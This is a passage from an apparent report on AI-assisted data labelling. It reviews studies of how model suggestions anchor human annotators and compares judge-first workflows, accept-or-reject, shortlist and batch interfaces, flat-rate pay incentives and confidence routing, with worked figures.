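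The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the suggestion, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, even a small change can produce a large weight. Someone who goes from 40 to 44 after seeing a suggestion of 41 gets a weight of 4, and a few such cases can dominate an average. Researchers often clip the values to between 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide the true extent of anchoring.

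The weight also doesn't measure whether the revision improved the answer. In the example, moving from 40 to 55 cut the error from 20 points to 5 if the right answer was 60, but doubled it from 5 points to 10 if the right answer was 45. An average weight of 0.5 could also come from a group in which half the people copy every suggestion and the other half ignore them all.

How far people ought to move depends on how good the suggestions are. If the errors of person and model are independent and neither leans consistently high or low, the most accurate combination uses

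best weight = *p*² ÷ (*p*² + *m*²)

where *p* is the person's typical error and *m* is the model's (strictly, each is a root-mean-square error). When the two are equally good, the best weight is 0.5. If the person is typically off by 20 points and the model by 10, it is 0.8. In the research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people moved about 30% of the way toward advice on average, 45% of the way in a study of advice from algorithms, and 54% in a study of family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. Whether any of these figures is too high or too low depends on the quality of the advice.

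Categorical labels have no distances between them, so the equivalent measure is the reliance level defined earlier, the share of disagreements in which the annotator switches to the suggestion. It should be calculated separately for right and wrong suggestions, which gave 80% for right ones and 43% for wrong ones in the example of the comments. With more than two labels, the annotator and the model can disagree and both be wrong, and those cases need a separate count.

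### Pathologists who estimated twice

Rosbach and colleagues could compare each pathology expert's unaided estimate with the later one made with the AI's help. (The study of students reading knee X-rays also collected unaided answers.) They used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |suggestion − final|)

This measure equals the ordinary weight whenever the final answer lies between the first answer and the suggestion. But an expert who first answered 40, saw a suggestion of 70, and then changed her answer to 25 would get −0.5 on the ordinary measure and 0.25 on this one. The positive score makes her look somewhat reliant on advice that she moved away from.

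The mean was 0.51, but some of that may reflect the experts' own inconsistency, so it doesn't show that they moved halfway towards the AI's figure. The share of tumour cells is hard to judge by eye, and an expert who looks at the same image two weeks later will often give a different number with no AI involved. If she ignored the AI completely, and its figure was typically as close to her new estimate as her own old one was, the measure would still average about 0.5. People are probably more consistent with themselves than with a machine, so the score without any influence should be lower than that, but the study can't show how much lower.

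Rosbach and colleagues also predicted the aided estimates from the first estimates (weight 0.55) and the AI's figures (weight 0.44). This analysis has a similar weakness, because both numbers carry information about the true percentage and so would help predict a new estimate even by someone who had never seen the AI's figure. A control group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how much of the movement was anchoring.

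The experts had only ten seconds for half of the images. The mean was 0.54 with this countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference. Ordinary inconsistency affects both figures, so comparing them is more informative than either one alone. But the experts' unaided estimates were also less accurate under the countdown (off by 15.3 points on average instead of 13.6), so some of the extra movement may have come from looking less carefully.

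The AI probably helped overall, as the average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. But when Rosbach and colleagues counted only whether an estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold, they found 38 cases in which an expert abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one and 29 in which an expert abandoned a wrong answer for the AI's correct one.

### Wrong advice before and after a judgment

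In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to judge either before or after seeing an AI's suggestion. In their first experiment, 150 people from Spain read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI also rated each case, correctly for the first two and incorrectly for the third.

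For each case, everyone gave their own judgment without seeing the AI's rating, and in a separate step saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The groups differed only in the order of these steps. The table shows the share of people who were right about the third case.

| Third case, where the AI was wrong | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment, AI's rating off the screen | 66.2% | 36.8% |
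| Decision with the AI's rating on the screen | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The top row gives a clean measure of anchoring. Seeing the wrong rating made people 29 percentage points less likely to be right, even though the rating was no longer on the screen when they answered. The effect was just as clear on the first two cases, where the AI was right. Of those who saw the AI's rating first, 63.2% were right both times, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first.

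But most of the protection disappeared once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating, and their accuracy fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. The other group's final accuracy was 36.8%, and the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance, since each had only about 75 people. Judging first therefore did little to improve the final answers in this experiment, and a project that wanted labels free of the model's influence would have had to keep the first answers.

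Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up with the AI's wrong rating, 32 kept or chose the right one and, by subtraction, 32 settled on "medium". Counting only accepted errors would have missed the people who settled on "medium", though many of them had presumably been right before the AI's rating led them to hedge.

In a second experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 260 people rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases with clearer evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average rating was 18 among people who had not yet seen the AI's rating and 28 among those who had. So a wrong suggestion moved answers even in cases that people could easily resolve on their own.

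In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared the final answers of 199 crowdworkers, who looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of its suggestions. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others used one of three cognitive forcing functions, which are designs meant to make people think. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to get it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

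| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI shown at once | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Wrong suggestions lowered participants' performance by 41 percentage points when they appeared immediately and by 22 points with the forcing designs, so forcing removed nearly half of the over-reliance. With forcing, participants picked the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%.

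Accuracy over all meals barely changed, though. Since the AI was wrong on only a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that the forcing designs lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% on the meals where it was right. People became better at rejecting bad suggestions but worse at accepting good ones. That trade would be worthwhile if the main goal is to catch the model's errors, but less so if the only goal is to get as many correct labels as possible.

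Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so they report the results together. These results support making people think before they accept a suggestion, but they don't show that judging first does this better than a delay or a button.

### Holding on to the first answer

People may defend an answer once they have given it, and so disregard good advice. The best evidence of this comes from *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022). Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet-care company Mars each read 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's assessments alongside the image. The other eight recorded their answers before clicking a button to reveal the assessments.

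The AI's interface put a red triangle next to any finding in which the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Findings just above and just below that threshold should be about equally likely to be real, so comparing them gives an estimate of the triangle's effect. Among radiologists who saw the AI's output at once, the share who marked a finding as present rose from 20% just below the threshold to 48% just above it. Among those who judged first, it rose from 25% to 40%. This second group hardly revised their judgments, so most of their 15-point rise must reflect real differences between the findings. Subtracting it from the first group's 28-point rise leaves 13 points, which is a fair estimate of the anchoring caused by showing the triangle early.

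Across all findings, annotators' final answers matched the AI's 91% of the time when they saw its answers immediately and 89% when they saw them later. Most findings were plainly absent, which raises both figures. The small difference came mainly from findings that were not critical to the animal's health. On critical findings that the AI had flagged, the two groups marked 67% and 65% as present.

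Fogliato and colleagues also measured accuracy on the findings that radiologists were least likely to disagree about. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who judged first were right more often than those who saw its suggestion at once (66% against 62%), but when the AI was right, they were right less often (94% against 96%). Because the AI was usually right, accuracy over all findings was almost the same, at 90% for judging first and 91% for seeing the suggestion at once.

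The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 answers. These included 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI's accuracy was 94%, and the rounded figures imply that it was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained. On those figures, the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had adopted the AI's answer whenever they disagreed with it. The reference answers were majority votes among radiologists who often disagreed with one another, so some of the AI's apparent advantage may not be real. Still, it is hard to believe that only 5% of the disagreements warranted a change.

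The participants in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* also changed few of their first labels. Eighteen people, half of whom had done research with social media data, each marked about 29 posts as related or unrelated to a topic of their choice, then wrote the instructions for the language model themselves. The average revision rate of 16.15% counts only the labels on which person and model disagreed. Each person's published rates imply a total of about 44 changes among all 517 first labels, or 9%. Two people made more than half of those changes, and six made none.

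It is unclear whether participants were right to keep their own labels, because the study has no reference standard and some of the AI labels look poor. One participant searched for posts about cars, told the model to label posts that discussed cars as related, and still disagreed with it on 25 of 27 posts. Another collected posts on mental health but told the model to look for the word "funds". No comparison group saw the AI's labels first, so the low rate of revision can't be attributed to the order of the steps.

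These results seem to contradict those of Agudo and colleagues, whose participants readily gave up correct answers. Expertise may explain part of the difference, since radiologists have better reasons than laypeople to trust their own judgment. The screens may also contribute. The radiologists' first answers stayed in place unless they changed them, while Agudo's participants saw the AI's rating with buttons to confirm or modify it, so they had to act to restore their own view. If the default matters this much, a project could adjust how readily people revise by choosing which answer carries over, though none of these studies tested that directly.

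Annotators who cling to their first answers are not a problem for a team that wants to test its model, because the test needs judgments that the model did not shape. But clinging does hurt a team that wants the most accurate labels. That team could send disagreements to a second person who has no first answer to defend and who sees both answers without knowing which came from the model.

### Careless first answers

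An annotator who knows that help is coming may not try very hard at first. If so, her first answers would be worse than labels she made without expecting suggestions, and comparing her first and final answers would overstate how much the suggestions improve her work.

None of these experiments properly tests whether expecting a suggestion affects annotators' first answers. That would require comparing those answers with the answers of people who know they will get no help. Hiding the suggestion on random items would not be enough, because annotators would still expect it while answering.

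The little indirect evidence available suggests the opposite, at least for professionals. The radiologists in Fogliato's study often spent little time on an image after revealing the AI's assessments, and their final answers were almost as accurate as those of colleagues who had the AI from the start. Since they revised so little, their first answers must have been nearly as good. But this was a short study of their own profession, and crowdworkers on a long job might behave differently.

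Duolingo's rule gives annotators a reason to take care, because a careless first label usually becomes the final one. Projects that allow revision could base quality checks and bonuses on annotators' first answers to items with known labels. If the accuracy of these first answers fell after the team introduced suggestions, carelessness would be one likely cause.

### The extra step

People who judge first tend to find the AI less useful. In Fogliato's experiment, radiologists who saw the AI's assessments immediately called them useful on 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who had to answer first. The gap grew from under 10 points for the first five images to about 30 points for the last five, so people did not get used to the extra step. When asked whether the AI made them faster, those who saw its assessments immediately gave an average rating of 4.2 out of 7, and those who answered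 first gave 2.5. With 19 people, these comparisons are imprecise, and only the one about speed came close to the usual standard of significance (p = 0.05).

Buçinca's crowdworkers rated the forcing designs as more complex than a suggestion shown immediately (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Dislike of these designs was concentrated among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who also had the clearer gains. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (both the ingredient and the best substitute) from 2% to 11% in this group and from 3% to 6% among everyone else, though the second gain was not significant. If annotators differ in the same way, the extra step will help least with those most inclined to take shortcuts.

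Users can still like a tool that requires an extra step. The social media researchers had to label by hand before they could use the AI, and they gave the platform an average usability score of 79.7 out of 100, above the common benchmark of 68. However, that score covers the whole platform, and they had no other version to compare it with.

The evidence on whether judging first takes longer is mixed. Fogliato's two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image, but individuals varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference of more than a minute. The AI was also unlikely to save much time, because it did not fill in any answers and the radiologists had to work through the findings either way. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) reports that people under time pressure were significantly faster when the AI's advice came before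 their decision than when it came after.

For data annotation, the main drawback of judging first is losing the time that pre-annotation would have saved. In the earlier example, labelling an item from scratch took 40 seconds, checking a suggestion took 15, and correcting suggestions that were 90% accurate took an average of 19.5 seconds per item. The totals below apply those times to the 1,000 comments, 160 of which produce a disagreement.

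| Workflow | Seconds per item | Hours per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the model's labels | 19.5 | 5.4 |
| Label from scratch | 40 | 11.1 |
| Judge first, see suggestions only on disagreements | 42.4 | 11.8 |
| Judge first, see every suggestion | 55 | 15.3 |
| Judge first on a random fifth, correct the model's labels on the rest | 26.6 | 7.4 |

A second look probably takes less than 15 seconds, because the annotator has just examined the item. Even so, judging first on every item takes at least as long as labelling without suggestions. It makes sense when the alternative is labelling from scratch, because showing suggestions only where they differ from the annotator's answer adds just 6% to the time and gives annotators a chance to catch their own mistakes. A project that relies on pre-annotation to stay within budget can have annotators judge first on a random fifth of its items.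 In this example, that adds two hours and yields 200 first answers that the suggestions for those items could not have influenced.

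## Accept-or-reject interfaces compared with fuller labelling

Asking annotators to judge an item first changes when they see the machine's suggestion, while the screen design changes what they must do with it. *DALL* (2026), which presents a labelling system built on language models, observes that people increasingly validate or correct a model's labels instead of producing every label themselves. Agreeing with the model is easier on some screens than on others.

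| Screen | To agree | To disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no to one label | One click | One click, often followed by a correction |
| Ranked shortlist | One click | One click if the right label is listed, otherwise a search |
| Batch approval | One click for many items | Find each wrong item and take it out |
| Blank form beside the suggestion | Enter the label | Enter a different label |

### What a "yes" leaves out

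With only two possible labels, accepting or rejecting a suggestion amounts to choosing a label, because an annotator who rejects "abusive" has chosen "acceptable". With 20 labels, a rejection leaves 19 candidates, and an acceptance shows only that the annotator found the label good enough. She may have preferred one of the other 19.

Suppose 100 people look at a photo of a Norfolk terrier, a breed that closely resembles the Norwich terrier. When asked only whether the photo shows a Norwich terrier, 80 say yes. When asked to choose between the two breeds, 65 pick Norfolk. If the model proposes "Norwich terrier", an accept-or-reject interface records 80% approval for a label that most of them would not have chosen.

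ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 classes, became a standard test of image recognition. Its creators collected photos for each class by typing its name into search engines. They then showed crowdworkers a grid of these photos with a description of the class and asked them to select every photo that contained such an object. The workers did not know what the other classes were. Although the proposed labels came from image searches, the task was the same as checking a model's labels one at a time.

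In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) repeated the workers' task with more labels on 10,000 of the photos. For each photo, they asked about ImageNet's own label and the top five guesses of ten models, about 14 different labels in all. On nearly 40% of the photos, workers accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. Even when a photo seemed to show a single object, workers often accepted as many as ten classes.

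The team then showed the most widely accepted labels, usually fewer than five per photo, to new workers and asked them to choose one for each object. These workers chose far fewer labels, partly because the instructions allowed only one per object. But their choice for the main object matched ImageNet's label on only about 80% of the photos, although that label was among the options.

Only some of the other 20% are mistakes in ImageNet. More than a fifth of the photos contain objects from several classes, so more than one label can be right. Ordinary workers also can't reliably tell apart ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier, which made their approval a weak check. Someone who can't distinguish two breeds will approve either name, so the photo keeps whichever one the search engine attached to it.

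The workers more likely accepted so many photos because of the question, which Tsipras and colleagues call somewhat leading, than to save effort. On this screen, they had to click to accept a photo but could reject it by doing nothing. Making rejection easier would not have changed the answers of workers who saw no reason to reject.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for ImageNet's test photos with a more robust procedure, and found that the original labels were no longer the best predictors of the new ones. Recent models had also improved much less on the new labels than on the old, which suggests that some of their apparent progress came from learning the quirks of the original labelling.

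A list of several labels can still omit the correct one. The options in the second task came from ImageNet and ten models, so they could not include a correct label that none of these sources had proposed. Whole objects can be omitted in the same way. Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2024), in *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, describe blurring faces in video, where one missed face can identify a person throughout the recording. An annotator who can only approve or reject the boxes a model has drawn cannot add a face it missed. A model that proposes more boxes, including doubtful ones, reduces this risk but gives the annotator more false boxes to reject.

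### Checking boxes instead of drawing them

Yes-or-no screens remain popular because they can be extremely fast. To train a program that finds objects in photos, developers usually pay people to draw a tight box around each object. Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016), in *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, replaced all the drawing with checking. They began with about 3,550 photos and a list of which of 20 classes, such as dog or bird, each photo contained. Their method repeats three steps:

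1. The program proposes one box for each listed class in a photo.
2. An annotator presses 1 if the box fits and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program retrains on the approved boxes, rules out the areas around the rejected ones, and proposes new boxes for the photos that still need them.

A box counts as fitting if it overlaps enough with the ideal box, by the rule

overlap = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside either box ≥ 0.5

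Each check took 1.6 seconds on average. The table compares the resulting programs by mean average precision, a score from 0% to 100% for how well a program finds objects in new photos.

| Method | Annotation time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Check proposed boxes | 5.8 hours | 45% |
| Draw every box | 33 to 53 hours | 51% |
| Draw boxes for the same time as checking | 5.8 hours | 30% to 33% |

When only a few hours are available for annotation, checking clearly produces a better program than drawing. Drawing produces a better one if there is enough time for it, and the difference was 8 points (66% against 58%) with a stronger network and more photos.

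Papadopoulos and colleagues report that checking boxes is six to nine times faster than drawing them. The lower figure is fairer because it excludes quality control from both tasks. The drawing times come from an earlier crowdsourcing project, whose workers took 26 seconds per box, or 42 seconds including quality control, and the 5.8 hours of checking include no quality control. The checkers were also five people from the researchers' university who had studied examples of the overlap rule, rather than crowd workers.

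At the end, 83% of the boxes fitted, up from 43% before anyone checked them. With a simulated annotator who applied the rule perfectly, the figure reached 95%, so human error probably explains much of the shortfall. The team reports that 14.8% of "yes" judgments and 8.5% of "no" judgments were wrong, which it describes as a slight lean toward "yes". Both kinds of error were hard to undo because the program never showed an approved box again and stopped looking near a rejected one. However, most errors involved boxes close to the 0.5 threshold and did little harm to the finished program.

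Rejecting a box took no more effort than accepting it, because the annotator did not have to draw a better one. The drawback was that annotators had to make repeated checks. At 1.6 seconds each, 5.8 hours is enough for about 13,000 checks, or nearly three for every box.

The team also asked annotators what was wrong with each rejected box, such as whether it covered only part of the object. In simulations, this reduced the number of checks. But with real annotators, each check took 2.4 seconds, the total time rose to 7.7 hours, and the finished program still scored 45%. Some of the extra time may have come from clicking on-screen buttons instead of pressing a key.

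### Shortlists

A shortlist makes it easier to disagree with the model's first choice, because the right label may be listed just below it. Desmond and colleagues tested an assistant that suggests the labels a model ranks as most probable for each item (*Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling Through an AI Assisted Interface*, 2021). The suggestions made people faster and more accurate, especially when they included the right label.

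A better model could improve the shortlist but also make people more likely to accept its remaining mistakes. Annotators may trust the model more, and its mistakes may be harder to spot because they tend to fall on difficult items.

Suppose people accept 10% of a weaker model's wrong labels and 25% of a stronger one's. If the weaker model's top label is wrong on 40% of items, people accept wrong labels on 4% of all items. The stronger model would have to be wrong on fewer than 16% of items for people to accept fewer wrong labels from it.

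Shortlists can also lead people to settle for an answer that is only partly right. In Yuan (2022), *Human-AI Collaboration for Policy Document Annotation*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, crowdworkers answered questions about a text on pandemic school closures, including which country the policy came from. With AI assistance, the screen listed five candidate answers, and clicking one copied it into the answer box, where the worker could edit it.

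| Answer to the country question | No suggestions | Suggestions chosen as good |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 55 | 9 |
| Country plus irrelevant text | 7 | 55 |
| No country | 2 | 0 |

Most people who had to type the answer wrote something like "UK". Most of those with suggestions submitted the country along with text that didn't belong in the answer. They could have deleted the extra text in seconds, but the suggestion was close enough to accept. On another question, which asked for a summary, 62 of 64 people with good suggestions got full marks, compared with 3 of 64 without. People could get full marks by accepting the good suggestion because it already met all the scoring criteria.

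People finished in about 7 minutes with good suggestions, 17 minutes with none and 27 minutes with bad ones. The 27-minute figure is hard to interpret because the bad suggestions seem to have come with a different document. Yuan also approved only 192 of 567 submissions, so these times cover only the approved third.

### Batches

Batch screens group items that a model considers similar and let the annotator label them all at once. IBM's *AI assisted data labeling with interactive auto label* describes such a tool, which groups predicted labels for people to review and apply in bulk. Agreeing takes almost no effort per item, but to disagree, the annotator has to examine every item and remove the ones that don't belong.

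*PEANUT* (2023), which describes a tool for labelling video and sound, reports that batching speeds up annotation but warns that people may give a whole batch one label without looking closely because "the AI model thought that they were all similar". The tool groups neighbouring video frames, and annotators label only key frames. Its designers expect a guided workflow, video playback and thumbnail previews to reduce over-reliance.

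Even a good model makes it risky to approve a batch at a glance. If 95% of the labels are right and errors fall at random, the chance that a batch of 20 contains at least one error is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

In practice, errors may cluster, because a model that confuses two kinds of item will tend to put them in the same group. Some batches would then be entirely correct and others would contain many errors. An annotator can easily spot one cat among 19 dogs, but has no such contrast to rely on when every item in a batch has the same mistake.

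*Collaborative Learning of Semi-Supervised Clustering and Classification for Labeling Uncurated Data* (2020) reports that labelling was drastically faster when the screen showed images in groups. The user picks out the misplaced images and gives the rest a single label. Only one user was tested, and that user labelled the same images with and without the groups, so memory probably helped in whichever session came second. The time saved also doesn't show how many misplaced images the user overlooked.

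### Checking a language model's labels

Two experiments from 2025 compare checking a language model's labels with labelling from scratch, and their results on speed differ. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first reviewed a model's yes-or-no labels for the sentiment and emotions in 40 texts. They agreed with the model, and with each other, 70% to 80% of the time. The team then removed the model's labels and had the annotators label the texts themselves. This took about 50% longer, and agreement fell only slightly. The team went back to checking the model's labels for the next 160 texts.

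Checking saved about a third of the time. The small drop in agreement is only weak evidence that the labels were free of anchoring. With two annotators and 40 texts, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and both annotators had already seen how the model labelled this kind of text. They also labelled by intuition, without definitions of the emotions, so there was no reference standard to show which labels were better.

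Suggestions did not make the crowdworkers faster in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. When the team repeated the test with community conversations from Boston, the average time per excerpt rose from 72 seconds without suggestions to 84 seconds with them, although the assisted group again had an extra question to answer. The difference in interfaces may partly explain the contrast with *Divide, Cache, Conquer*. Schroeder's workers usually saw a list of suggested tags under the excerpt and then had to work through seven or nine questions, depending on the dataset. To accept a tag, they had to find the right question and select the tag there. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, the annotators verified labels that the model had already assigned.

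In Schroeder's study, majorities of workers adopted most of GPT-4's tags whether these appeared as highlights on the answer form or in a list, which took more work to accept from. If workers anchored mainly because accepting was easy, the list should have produced much less anchoring.

Workers with suggestions also reported understanding the task better and feeling more confident. But they did no better than unaided workers on built-in comprehension questions, and about 12% of all answers to these questions were wrong. Annotators' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an interface works.

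### How unequal effort affects pay

Many annotators earn a flat rate per task, which *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024) describes as the default on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Under a flat rate, annotators earn less per hour on items that take longer. Suppose a project pays one cent per item, accepting a suggestion takes 3 seconds, and rejecting it and entering the right label takes 20. An annotator would then earn $12 an hour by accepting every suggestion, but $1.80 an hour by correcting every one.

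An annotator who accepts everything completes 1,200 items an hour and earns $12.00. One who rejects 15% of the suggestions spends an average of

0.85 × 3 + 0.15 × 20 = 5.55 seconds

per item. She completes 649 items an hour and earns $6.49. If 15% of the suggestions really are wrong, she loses 46% of her pay for doing the job properly, and her colleague delivers labels that are 85% accurate.

Each rejection takes 17 extra seconds, in which an annotator could have earned 5.7 cents by accepting other suggestions. The project could pay that much more for every rejection, but if it paid any more, annotators would gain by rejecting correct suggestions. It could instead plant errors and deduct money from annotators who accept them. If one wrong suggestion in 20 is planted, the deduction would have to be at least $1.13 to make rejection worthwhile, which is the pay for 113 items. That would be hard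 to justify, because careful people often miss planted errors. Under hourly pay, rejecting suggestions doesn't directly reduce earnings, unless the project also sets a quota.

These figures assume that someone who accepts everything still takes 3 seconds per item. If she accepts one item a second without reading it, she earns $36.00 an hour. For many tasks, skipping the reading saves more time than skipping the correction. In *How to Query An Oracle?* (2021), volunteers decided which images belonged to the same class. Comparing three images took almost 50% longer than comparing two, although it involved three pairwise comparisons instead of one. Volunteers spent most of the time looking at the images rather than entering answers. People who don't look therefore still earn more per hour, even when "accept" and "reject" are equally easy to click.

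### Making agreement and disagreement equally easy

A project can reduce the difference in effort by making acceptance harder or rejection easier. The table continues the example, still at one cent per item.

| Screen | Hourly pay, accepts everything | Hourly pay, rejects 15% | Pay lost by rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject and correct | $12.00 | $6.49 | 46% |
| The same, plus a 5-second reason for every answer | $4.50 | $3.41 | 24% |
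| Reject with one click, another person corrects | $12.00 | $12.00 | None |

Requiring a reason for both answers halves the relative loss, but it nearly doubles the time a careful annotator needs, from 5.55 to 10.55 seconds per item, so the project would have to raise its pay rate. The extra time may shrink with practice. Crowdworkers who had to support their ratings of web pages with a specific form of rationale gave more reliable ratings and, once experienced, took almost no longer. However, they were not reviewing a machine's labels, and someone who wants to accept everything can write the same reason each time. Requiring a reason only for rejections would make the problem worse, because it adds to the work of disagreeing.

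Letting another person make the corrections removes the loss. Total labour rises only from 5.55 to 6 seconds per item, because the second person has to read the rejected items again. Beck and colleagues proposed this split because having to type a correction discouraged people from rejecting suggestions, but they did not test it. Papadopoulos and colleagues came close to testing it, with a program in place of the second person, but they had no comparison group that had to redraw the boxes it rejected. Easy rejection could also encourage annotators to hand difficult items to the second person, who should therefore be free to restore the original label.

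In Berzak's study, reviewers had to delete a sign after every word they approved, yet their labels were still biased towards the parser that had supplied the suggestions. The study had no comparison group that could approve whole sentences at once, so we cannot tell how much worse the bias would have been without the word-by-word step.

Showing alternatives has better support. Tsipras and colleagues found that people who chose among several labels settled on fewer of them, and Desmond and colleagues found higher accuracy with a shortlist than without one. But a ranked list shows annotators which label the model ranked highest. Listing the labels in random order would hide the ranking and make each listed label equally easy to choose, but annotators would lose some useful information and might take longer to find the right label.

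Adding an explanation to the suggestion is a less promising remedy. *Prompting in the Dark* (2025) reports that people who saw a language model's explanations agreed with each other more, because they sided with the model more often. It argues that people check a suggestion when the expected benefit outweighs the mental effort, and that reading an explanation of a text label also takes effort. It recommends cognitive forcing instead. This reduced over-reliance in Buçinca's experiment, but a 30-second wait would make little sense for items that take 3 seconds to check.

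A team can test any of these remedies on its own data by planting the same errors in two interfaces and randomly assigning each annotator to one of them.

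## Showing help only on items where the model is uncertain

Annotators who review every suggestion spend most of their time on labels that were already right. Confidence routing avoids this by keeping the model's label where its confidence is high and sending only the other items to people. It also removes anchoring from most of the data, because annotators never see the suggestions for high-confidence items. But the model's confident mistakes enter the final labels without review, and people spend all their time on items where the model's help is least reliable. An interface that works well on ordinary data may therefore work badly on these items.

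### How routing works

The procedure has five steps.

1. The model labels every item, and the team estimates its confidence in each label.
2. On items with known labels, the team checks whether higher confidence really means higher accuracy.
3. The team chooses a confidence threshold.
4. Labels above the threshold stand, and people label the remaining items.
5. The team decides whether those people see the model's label, its reasoning, its sources or nothing.

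A team first has to find the items where the model is uncertain, and it can do this by asking a language model how sure it is. In a dissertation that includes a study of satellite-image labelling, Beck reports that combining people and models could cut costs while keeping quality, especially when the team used the model's self-reported uncertainty. A team can also use the probability that the model assigns to its label, but this probability is unavailable for many commercial models.

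Repeated sampling needs neither. Jain and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to check one sentence at a time. It splits the sentence into factual claims, searches the web, selects quotations as evidence, explains what they imply about each claim and gives a verdict of "accurate" or "inaccurate". The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded the outputs that broke the required format, which left about 33. The majority verdict became the AI's label, and

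confidence = outputs with the majority verdict ÷ all valid outputs

If the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs, the sentence gets that label with 61% confidence. With two possible verdicts, confidence can't fall below 50%.

A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the items where its confidence is 70%, and similarly at other confidence levels. The fact-checker was fairly well calibrated. When a model isn't well calibrated, a team can use items with known labels to fit a curve that converts its raw confidence into observed accuracy.

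The threshold should send an item to people when they are more likely than the model to get it right. The effect on the finished labels is

gain in accuracy = share of items routed × (people's accuracy on them − model's accuracy on them)

People's accuracy matters only on the items routed to them, so they can improve the labels even if they are less accurate than the model overall. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) limit the share of items that can be routed to people, then use a grid search to find the thresholds that give the highest accuracy within that limit. Their task was to spot animals in photos from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They calculated that sending volunteers just 1% of the photos would be more accurate than using either the AI (97.2%) or a typical volunteer (96.1%) alone.

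### Rebuilding the fact-checking result

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Three specially trained raters judged each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the reference standard. Separately, 475 crowdworkers rated the sentences without help, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, single crowdworkers on 75.1% and crowd majorities on 80.6%. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majorities, which would still be below the AI.)

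The team set the threshold at 0.62. Their percentages translate into roughly these counts:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI right | AI wrong | Crowd majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 1,513 | 125 | Not used |
| 0.62 or below | 280 | 169 | 111 | 200 |
| All | 1,918 | 1,682 | 236 | |

On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd majority 71.3%. Replacing the AI's 169 correct labels with the crowd's 200 raises the total number of correct labels from 1,682 to 1,713, or 89.3%. The formula gives the same gain of 1.6 points, which is the 14.6% of sentences that were uncertain multiplied by the 10.8-point difference in accuracy.

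Relying more on the crowd would have made the labels worse. On the 1,638 confident sentences, the AI was right 92% of the time, while the figures for the whole set imply about 82% for crowd majorities. Routing works here because, on the uncertain sentences, the crowd's accuracy falls less than the AI's.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the 1.6 points may be a slight overestimate. However, other thresholds below 0.74 also gave better results than the AI alone.

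At the crowd's recorded pace of 25 ratings per hour, collecting 5.5 ratings on each of the 280 sentences takes about 61 hours, compared with 419 hours for the whole set. That is two hours of work for each additional correct label. A team also has to pay people to label some items on which the model is confident before it can know where to set the threshold.

Routed labels make a poor test of the model that produced them. The fact-checker would match the finished labels on all 1,638 sentences that no one reviewed. Of the other 280, it labeled 169 correctly and the crowd 200, so both must have been right on at least 89. Its measured accuracy would therefore be at least 90%, above its true accuracy of 87.7%, even though none of the crowdworkers had seen its suggestions.

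### Ten displays for the uncertain sentences

The AI was less accurate than the crowd on the uncertain sentences, but its searches might still have turned up something useful. To find out, Jain and colleagues drew ten groups of about 72 people from the same pool of raters, spread earlier participants evenly among them, and gave each group a different display. The results below cover the 280 routed sentences and average over individual raters, not majorities. "Better" and "worse" mark statistically significant differences from the unassisted group.

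| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3%, better | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
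| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
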